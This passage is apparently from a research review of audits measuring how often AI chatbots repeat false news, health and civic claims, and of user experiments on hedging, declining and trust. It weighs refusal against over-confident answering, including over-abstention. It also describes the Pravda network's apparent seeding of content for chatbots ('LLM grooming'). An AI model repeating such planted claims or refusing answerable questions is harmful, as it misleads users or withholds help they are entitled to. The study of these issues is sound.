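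This split is a rough estimate, because nobody knows how the chatbots of 2024 would have answered the prompts they declined. If they were good at choosing when to decline, those were the prompts they were most likely to get wrong. For the lost non-responses to explain the whole rise, 17 of the 31, or 55%, would have had to become false replies, about twice the rate among the prompts they did answer. That is possible, but a chatbot that follows a rule about elections declines those prompts whether or not it would get them wrong.

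Whether the chatbots improved overall depends on the penalty for errors. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in a press release that the broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as well as repeated falsehoods, fell from 49% to 35%, although the subtitle said that the average fail rate had doubled. If a debunk earns 1 point, a non-response 0 and a repeated falsehood −L, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18L per 100 replies and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35L. These scores are equal when L is about 0.82, so the later chatbots are better only if repeating a hoax does less than about four fifths as much harm as refuting it does good. At L = 1, the later chatbots score 30 points and the earlier ones 33.

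The August 2025 results also varied greatly by chatbot. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific, 2025) reproduces NewsGuard's figures, in which the share of false replies ranges from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at about 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. All the chatbots answered every prompt, so a chatbot can answer every question and still repeat fewer than a third of the false claims put to it.

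Not every chatbot followed the average. Euronews (2025) reports that Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, repeated falsehoods in 37% of replies in both years. Perplexity's rate rose from zero to 46%, which accounts for nearly 5 points of the average's 17-point rise. Perplexity has always searched the web, so the arrival of web search is unlikely to explain its decline.

### An unsteady series

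The comparison between the two Augusts also depends heavily on the choice of month. The table compares these two rounds with seven others. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) gives the June 2025 figures, and the rest come from NewsGuard's monthly summaries for July 2024, September to December 2024, and July 2025. The last column is the number of false replies divided by the total number of false replies and debunks.

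| Round | False | Non-response | Debunk | False, out of substantive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
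| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The trend in false claims depends on which months are compared. From July 2024 to July 2025, non-responses fell from 29% to 5% and false claims from 30% to 20%, which suggests that chatbots were answering more questions and answering them better. The comparison between Augusts starts from one of the two lowest rates of false claims in the table and ends at one of the highest.

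The monthly changes do not show false claims consistently rising as non-responses fall, either. Non-responses fell by 11 points between August and September 2024 without any rise in false claims. In December, false claims rose by nearly 14 points although non-responses had also increased. Between July and August 2025, false claims rose by 15 points, although non-responses could fall by only 5 points before reaching zero. Across the nine rounds, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.2. A negative correlation is consistent with NewsGuard's explanation, but this one is far too weak to mean much with nine data points.

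Much of the variation probably comes from which claims are tested. If the 300 replies were independent, chance would typically move a rate of 18% or 35% by two or three points. But replies about the same claim tend to be right or wrong together, and each claim accounts for a tenth of the replies in a round. Replacing a hoax that hardly any chatbots repeat with one that most repeat can move the overall rate by five points or more.

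Talbot and Olson describe a hoax from June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Social media posts used a screenshot from Flightradar24, a flight-tracking website, to claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, an airline based in Luxembourg. NewsGuard checked the flight history and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, which Flightradar24 and Cargolux confirmed. Six days after the claim appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact.

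NewsGuard suggests that the July 2025 result was better partly because the month was quieter for news. When news breaks quickly, false claims can spread before anyone has published a correction for a chatbot to find.

NewsGuard has also changed the audit's design. It ran the January 2025 round in seven languages, with fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, and devoted the May 2025 round to claims from one Russian network of websites. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), the rate for 11 chatbots was a little over 28%, close to the figure for June 2025. The company repeated the audit in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate. The only clear trend in these results since 2024 is that non-responses had nearly disappeared by the summer of 2025.

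NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data that AI companies can use as a safeguard, and it now runs its own news chatbot. To promote the chatbot, NewsGuard says that the leading models spread false claims 35% of the time on average over more than a year of monthly reviews. But 35% is the figure for August 2025 alone, and the nine rounds in the table average about 27%. The company's commercial interest is a reason to prefer the full series to the advertised figure. It doesn't make the individual findings wrong, and the cargo plane report gives enough detail for others to check.

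### Comparing chatbots with search engines

A chatbot's rate of false replies is hard to judge without comparing it with what people would have found otherwise. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test that includes this comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, or from groups aligned with them. Researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative, then put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

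In one narrative, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine for a Russian attack in June that damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. NPR checked whether each reply began with an accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other counted as "muddled". The remaining quarter includes both muddled replies and complete failures.

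NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the false narrative uncritically. This standard favors search engines, because a page passes if it contains one good link, even if the user clicks on another. Chatbots still failed to challenge the narratives less often than search engines failed by this standard. This is fairly strong evidence that, for these narratives, asking a chatbot was at least as safe as an ordinary search.

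The AI-written summaries above search results debunked the narratives most of the time, but less often than chatbots did, and they left them unchallenged more often than the search links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, DuckDuckGo's debunked fewer, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries, so its result is based on few examples.

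A Google spokesperson objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection has some merit, because a muddled reply can contain a correct warning. When researchers asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The source was a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did warn that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse the paragraphs before them.

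Under this scoring, a reply of "I don't know" would receive three noes and count as a complete failure, the same as repeating the propaganda. The test therefore measures how often chatbots recognized false narratives, but not how often they admitted they couldn't tell.

The result also doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025. NPR left out the malign prompts, and some of the narratives were seven months old, which gave fact-checkers time to refute them. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading.

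### Audits of news, health and public services

Other auditors begin with questions that people might ask and check the replies for any kind of error. The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 replies in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

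EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbot replies. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The accuracy figure is more relevant to misinformation, since a reply can credit the wrong newspaper and still be true.

Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. In answers to questions about BBC news, the rate of significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one, according to ASIS International.

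A companion guide from the BBC and EBU lists "refusal to answer legitimate news questions" and "over-confident tone" as separate faults. Separating them is sensible because training that corrects one can easily make the other worse. NewsGuard's fail rate, by contrast, counts a refusal as a failure no matter how little reliable reporting is available.

In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, published a test of whether AI search tools could identify news articles and credit their sources. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that eight tools received 200 articles each, from 20 publishers, and gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity had the lowest rate, at 37%. (The Next Web dates the test to spring 2024, but the tools included Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025.)

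ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 queries. It was completely right on 28% of them and completely wrong on 57%. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, it would have scored higher by declining every query. It could have replied "I couldn't find this article," and users would have lost little. But the test measures only how well a tool traces quotations, and one that does this badly may still summarize the news accurately.

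#### Health questions

In a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five health topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (HealthDay, 2026). Two experts rated the 250 replies and judged 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots rarely refused to answer.

The quality of replies varied more by topic than by chatbot. Replies about vaccines and cancer were the best, and those about nutrition and athletic performance were the worst. One plausible reason is that health authorities have published a great deal on vaccines, while much of the writing on sports nutrition comes from people selling products. None of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list of references.

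The researchers chose questions on subjects prone to misinformation, so their finding that half the answers were problematic may not apply to health answers in general. They tested the chatbots in February 2025 (BMJ Future Health, 2026), and companies have since replaced the models behind them. The study is therefore better evidence of which topics lead to errors than of how often chatbots make errors now.

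#### Everyday questions about government and public life

The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, ran a test closer to ordinary use. It gave models more than 22,000 prompts about public services, such as how to apply for a welfare benefit, and compared the replies with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many replies were correct but quality varied, especially on less common subjects. The models tried to answer every query and rarely said they didn't know. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, an error that could lead someone to pay for a lawyer unnecessarily.

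In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given its staff misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity wrote about them. The subjects included wars and AI-generated images. These individual cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show that chatbots can still repeat a false claim after a reliable correction is online.

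In the second study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. The typical faults were outdated facts, missing caveats about differences between the four nations of the United Kingdom, and answers that changed from day to day.

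TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, reports that DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. It also reports that several chatbots, asked when England had last won a major football trophy, correctly gave the women's 2025 victory on some days but answered 2022 on others.

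Gemini made a less obvious mistake about how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from a running total of 14,526 up to 1 August and got 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer was too high. No web page contained the false figure, and a user would have needed to check Gemini's calculation to notice the error.

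The answers to most of these questions were available online, so "I don't know" would have been a poor reply. Including a date would have helped more, as in "according to a page from June, the prime minister is...". Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, pointed out that the chatbots used the same confident tone for current, outdated and incorrect answers.

### Deliberate seeding or a shortage of reliable pages

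NewsGuard blames much of chatbots' repetition of falsehoods on people who publish them for chatbots to find. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of replies to relevant prompts. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had warned in February that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

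The network's scale fits that suspicion. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. These articles could affect a chatbot if developers include them in training data, so that the model learns the claims, or if the chatbot's search engine returns them when a user asks about the subject.

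Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer data voids as another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns mostly unreliable pages. In Manchester and Bern, the researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5% of replies repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites (UTS, 2025).

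Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) attribute those references to Pravda sites to gaps in the available information, not to manipulation of the models. Some of their prompts came from NewsGuard's work. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* reports that asking whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, produced no references to Pravda sites. In the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) article, the writer also tried that claim and another of NewsGuard's on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

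NewsGuard replies in its methodology notes that later replications will give different results because journalists will have published corrections by then, and the chatbots cite them. This defends the original audit, but it also supports the data void explanation. If the models had learned the false claims in training, a few new web pages would be less likely to change the chatbots' answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a search result can override something a model learned in training.

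NewsGuard's May 2025 round, which used only claims from the Pravda network, is also evidence against a very effective grooming campaign. The chatbots failed to counter these claims 24% of the time, including non-responses. The fail rate on general news claims was 40% in June and 25% in July. The chatbots therefore failed no more often on claims from a network built to influence them than on general news claims. The rounds used different claims, so this comparison is only suggestive.

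Alyukov and colleagues describe their study as a small-scale analysis, and its 13 prompts can't rule out successful seeding on other subjects. People who seed false stories can also exploit a data void, or even create one. Lawfare describes false stories that Zelensky bought luxury properties with stolen Western aid. The stories name assets such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus and a superyacht called "My Legacy". Reliable outlets had little reason to link these names with Zelensky before the stories appeared, so a search for Zelensky and either name would mostly find the hoax. When NewsGuard tested these stories, several chatbots repeated them and cited Russian propaganda sites.

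Chatbots can also repeat false claims that nobody planted to deceive them. The British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which NewsGuard rates 75 out of 100 for reliability, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it rates 100, both carried the cargo plane story. NewsGuard's own chatbot generally draws on sources that score at least 60, so its filter would have admitted both. Restricting a chatbot to trustworthy publishers helps against the Pravda network but doesn't stop it from repeating those publishers' mistakes.

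A shortage of reliable pages can't explain all the false replies either, since Full Fact found some even after it had published its corrections. A search engine still has to find the right page, and the model has to give it more weight than the others. In July 2025 NewsGuard observed that some chatbots treated fact-checks and hoax sites as equally credible, and seemed to take frequent repetition as a sign of consensus. Models do much better when someone selects the evidence for them, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

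#### Where abstention comes in

These explanations concern different steps in producing a false reply, so they can all be true of the same case. For example, reliable sources may not have covered a subject, someone publishes a falsehood about it, and a chatbot finds the falsehood and repeats it without saying how weak the evidence is. Only the last step involves abstention, but the chatbot's developer controls that step most directly. A more cautious reply would help whether the false page came from a propagandist or a careless newspaper.

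In controlled tests by Xie and colleagues, models seldom declined to answer an unanswerable question when all the retrieved documents appeared to support an answer. This suggests why developers can't count on models to abstain automatically. A new hoax creates similar conditions, because the first pages about it usually present it as true.

A chatbot could still detect other signs, as some already do, such as a story that comes from only one source or that no official body has confirmed. When NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. A reply like this corrects the reader's impression without giving the true number.

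The audits best support the explanation that false claims reach chatbots because reliable pages are scarce. NPR reports that a working paper by Wack also found more inaccurate replies where questionable sources were common and reliable ones sparse. Deliberate seeding of false claims evidently works in some cases, but there is much weaker evidence that it has corrupted the models through their training data. It is harder to judge how much better abstention would help, because these auditors did not control what the chatbots' search engines returned. An experiment could give the same chatbot the same pages with and without an instruction to withhold unconfirmed claims, then count the falsehoods it avoided and the true stories it failed to report.

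### Why the rates do not apply to ordinary use

A NewsGuard result of 35% does not mean that 35% of what chatbots write is false. The company selects claims because they are false, in circulation and likely to cause harm. Most people ask a chatbot about other things. Suppose that 1 in 100 questions resembles one in an audit, that a chatbot answers 35% of those falsely, and that it makes errors on 3% of all other questions. Its overall error rate is then about 3.3%. Halving the audit rate would reduce this only to about 3.1%. (Nobody outside the companies knows the true shares, so these figures are invented.)

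The published rate also depends on the mix of prompts. In a NewsGuard round, a third of the prompts are malign, meaning they imitate someone who wants to produce misinformation. If a chatbot repeated false claims in response to 10% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malign ones, its published rate would be 35%, although a person who asked neutrally would get a false claim only 10% of the time. NewsGuard defends the malign prompts by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but anyone who wants to know what ordinary users read needs separate results for each style of prompt.

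NewsGuard's average also gives every chatbot equal weight, so Pi counts as much as ChatGPT, which has far more users. Because the audits by NewsGuard and NPR contain only false claims, a chatbot that replied "that is false" to everything would get a perfect score. Real users also ask about surprising reports that turn out to be true. An audit that mixed true and false claims could detect a chatbot that rejects too many true ones, just as AbstentionBench uses answerable questions to detect over-abstention.

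Even with a broad set of questions, the error rate depends on what the auditor asks and how strictly someone grades the replies. Forum AI, an American startup, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions in a study published in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, while Full Fact's staff graded by hand and described their results as mixed. Both studies could be accurate, since a long answer can contain one small error and still be mostly right.

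Small changes in a question's wording can also affect accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes another audit of six commercial chatbots, whose accuracy on emerging news varied by region and fell sharply when the prompts were imperfect. Auditors tend to write clearer questions than users, who misremember names and dates.

To estimate how often chatbots make false claims in ordinary use, researchers would have to check every factual claim in a random sample of real conversations. The companies hold those conversations, and privacy is a good reason not to share them freely. Without such a study, audits are most useful for comparing chatbots that received the same prompts at the same time, and even then only large differences are meaningful. In August 2025, Claude repeated 3 false claims out of 30 and Gemini repeated 5. Replacing two of the 30 claims could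 have reversed their order, but it would hardly have closed the gap between Claude and Pi, which repeated 17.

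## How people receive and pass on confident false answers

An auditor who finds a false reply knows it could mislead someone, but not whether it has. For an invented answer to become misinformation, a user has to believe it and then act on it or repeat it. If the user repeats it, it may end up in a document that other people or models consult later. Experiments give good evidence that people believe confident wrong answers and use them in their decisions. Evidence that people pass these answers on comes mainly from cases that somebody caught, and very little evidence shows how often an invented answer gets back into a model.

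### Can readers tell knowledge from guesswork?

A user normally sees only the text of a reply, so the wording has to convey any doubt inside the model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that doubt people pick up. For 350 multiple-choice questions and 336 trivia questions, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The study had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

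The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

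In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations, from about nine words to over a hundred for GPT-3.5. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong (AUROC was 0.54 for the longest and 0.57 for the shortest). When Claude added that its imaginary PGGB fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange, the extra detail may well have made the answer more convincing.

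An older study suggests that people also miss errors when their task is to look for them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from three families on tasks that included sums, anagrams, geography and science questions. The newest models were 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and "avoidant". Larger models with more training as assistants gave more correct answers but avoided fewer questions, often giving plausible wrong answers instead. When people checked the models' output, they frequently accepted wrong answers to difficult questions.

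Avoidance in this study includes not only abstention but also refusals on ethical grounds and early models' rambling when it contained no answer, so part of the decline in avoidance only means that models stopped rambling. In follow-up notes, Zhou and colleagues give examples of newer models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempting tasks beyond their ability, but they call these examples anecdotal. Not every later model has continued the trend. GPT-5-mini, for instance, declined to answer most SimpleQA questions.

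The finding about people will probably hold for longer than those about the models, because better models don't make readers better at checking. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes that asking users to supervise the models is not a solution. That seems right for users who have only the reply, though it may be too pessimistic for those who have a good reference work at hand.

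### The reader's own "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to a language model makes people less willing to decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Everyone could decline to answer, but only some participants could consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that web pages seldom mention, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

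In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance. In the repeat, the rates were 44% and 3%.

In the three larger experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, which is the threshold rule with L = 1. In Studies 2 and 3, participants had to request the model's advice. In Study 4 it appeared automatically, much like the AI summaries above search results. The table gives results per 100 questions, first for people without the model and then for people with it. The number of wrong answers is 100 minus the other two columns.

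| Experiment | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 | 55 → 89 |
| Study 2, payment | 21 → 2 | 33 → 17 | 46 → 81 |
| Study 3, no payment | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 | 40 → 87 |
| Study 3, payment | 41 → 8 | 27 → 16 | 32 → 76 |
| Study 4, no payment | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 | 38 → 92 |
| Study 4, payment | 39 → 7 | 27 → 14 | 34 → 79 |

With the false advice, participants gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer refusals. Some must therefore have given up a right answer, or one they could have worked out, for the model's wrong one.

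People with the model were also more confident. In Study 2, people without the model or payment rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with the model rated their confidence at 76 and got 10% right.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2 they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in all three studies people with the model gave more correct answers when money was at stake. But they still declined far less often than people without the model. In Study 4, paid participants who saw the advice would have scored −65 per 100 questions, compared with −7 for those who didn't, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

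Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in refusals can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had little reason to suspect that the model was so poor on film details, and it is reasonable to follow a tool that is usually right. The experiments show how much harm deference does when the advice is false, but they don't show that participants were foolish to defer. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested a model that is usually correct, and they found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly.

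The participants typed their answers into a survey and had at most a few cents at stake. Someone preparing a talk or treating a patient has more to lose and may check more carefully. The effect of payment suggests this, but 10 cents is too little to test it well.

### Whether a hedge helps

If confident wording misleads people, a model could answer but make its doubt clear, and readers do respond to such wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

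A hedge has much less effect when a full answer follows it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's replies in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw only plain answers. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

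Participants who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw only plain answers. They also agreed with the system less often, 74.8% of the time compared with 80.9%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Hedges that matched the model's real uncertainty should help more.

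Even these gains did not make the system useful. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% of the questions right and also finished faster. About 93% of their answers drew on their own internet search, compared with 19% in the group with plain AI answers. This supports the idea that people given a ready answer skip the search that might have found the correct one. The AI answers included links, and many participants said they had read the linked sources, but according to click records they opened a link for only about a third of the questions.

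Participants who saw the first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25), and one complained that it was too "non-committal" to trust. This offers slight support for Xing's worry that users dislike an uncertain chatbot. The impersonal hedges did not make participants less willing to return, but they also did less to prevent mistakes.

People do not always read a hedge as a sign that the system lacks knowledge. Just over half of the participants who saw hedges thought the system could not answer the question properly. A few suspected its makers wanted to avoid liability, or that it had rules against giving medical advice. Someone who thinks "I'm not sure" is a legal formality may see no reason to check the answer.

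#### When better-placed trust does not lead to better decisions

Steyvers and colleagues showed people low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of each explanation, then kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, as measured by its internal probability. In these trials, people judged the reliability of the answers noticeably better than they had with ordinary explanations.

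But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because the questions were hard and participants had only their own knowledge and the model's reply. Doubting the reply didn't help them find a better answer. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of those questions. In the medical study, where people could search, the hedges did lead to more correct answers.

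The way a system displays uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty markings on individual tokens, on relations and on the whole output. People were about equally confident in the model under all three designs. But those who saw markings on tokens agreed with the model more often than those who saw markings on relations, and were more confident in their own answers.

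### Declining compared with hedging

None of these experiments with users included a chatbot that sometimes declined a whole question. The nearest substitute is the group without AI in the medical study, because its members had to find the answer themselves, as they would after an "I don't know". The table shows the share of participants' final answers that were right when the AI answered that question correctly and when it answered incorrectly.

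| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answer | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A plain answer raised users' accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. A wrong answer therefore did about three times as much harm as a right one did good, even though the study gave every question equal weight. This is the case L = 3, so users would on average have decided better with no answer if the AI's chance of being right was below the 75% threshold.

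For the first-person hedge, the gain was 11.3 points and the loss 12.7, so the threshold falls to about 53%. People did about as well with this hedge as with a plain answer when the AI was right, and much better when it was wrong. On these figures, a model has no reason to answer plainly. It should use a first-person hedge when it is at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and decline otherwise. By the same calculation, the impersonal hedge is no better than a plain answer, because it also made people less likely to accept correct answers.

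These thresholds are rough because they rest on eight questions and an analysis that Kim and colleagues call exploratory, and the figures for hedged and plain answers come from separate statistical models. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of declining. People in the group without AI knew from the start that they had to search, but someone who has just asked a chatbot may respond to "I don't know" by demanding a guess, asking another chatbot or giving up.

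The threshold also depends on what else the user can consult. Withholding a guess helps most when a better source is available. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who had only their own knowledge did worse when they chose a different answer from the model's, even on questions where the model was usually wrong. A clearly hedged guess would often be more useful to them than no answer.

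#### Removing the doubtful parts of an answer

A longer reply can answer in some places and decline in others. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this on 148 employees of IBM, who read short biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the facts in each biography were false. One group saw the original text, and another saw it with the false parts highlighted in orange. In a third version the researchers had cut the false parts and left "[..]" in their place, and in a fourth they had made them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". (A fifth version highlighted the true parts.)

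Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check. The group that saw the original text judged 78% of the statements correctly. Accuracy was 86% when the false parts had been cut and 90% when they had been made vague, but only 66% when they were highlighted as a warning.

The comparison is biased in favor of cutting, though, because the researchers used human labels to find the false parts. A model without those labels would cut some true statements and leave some false ones in. Readers also rated the cut version less complete (3.07 out of 5, against 3.45 for the original), although this difference could be due to chance.

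### Do occasional refusals make the other answers look more reliable?

When a chatbot sometimes admits ignorance, users may trust its other answers more, which could make the remaining false ones more persuasive. The extra trust is justified if the model chooses well what to decline. About 83% of the remaining answers from the imaginary model described earlier were right when it chose well, but still only 60% when it declined at random. Users would have no easy way to tell the two versions apart.

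Do and Geyer seem to have come closest to testing this. People who read biographies with the false parts visibly removed rated the AI's trustworthiness 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.22 among those who read the originals. But every remaining statement was true, so the higher trust was justified. Do and Geyer did not test whether gaps around a false statement would make people trust it more.

The medical study allows an indirect comparison of how people treated plain answers when the system hedged on other questions and when it never hedged, though Kim and colleagues did not test the differences for significance. People agreed with plain answers 80.9% of the time if the system never hedged, 79.5% if it used first-person hedges elsewhere, and 84.7% if it used impersonal ones. When the AI's plain answer was wrong, people were right 33.0% of the time if the system never hedged, 43.6% if it used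 first-person hedges elsewhere, and 32.8% if it used impersonal ones. There is no clear sign in these figures that doubt about some answers makes the others more convincing, and first-person hedges may even have made people warier in general.

However, hedging isn't the same as declining, and eight questions in one sitting may be too few for a reputation to form. A direct test would show two groups the same false answers from a chatbot that declines some other questions for one group and answers them all for the other. The researchers would also have to vary how well the chatbot chooses what to decline, and run the test long enough for people to learn what its refusals mean.

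### When a user repeats the answer

The difference between declining and hedging matters more when users pass answers on. Declining gives the user no answer to share, but a user told "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 1962" may write just "1962" in an email, and the next reader will never see the warning. It is unclear whether people usually keep or drop such warnings, because none of these experiments followed an answer past its first reader.

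Most of the evidence on how people receive and pass on confident false answers comes from lawsuits, because courts keep records and each side has a reason to check the other's sources. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) names *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, as one of the first AI hallucination cases identified. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions that supported Mata's side. He believed the results, and they went into a brief.

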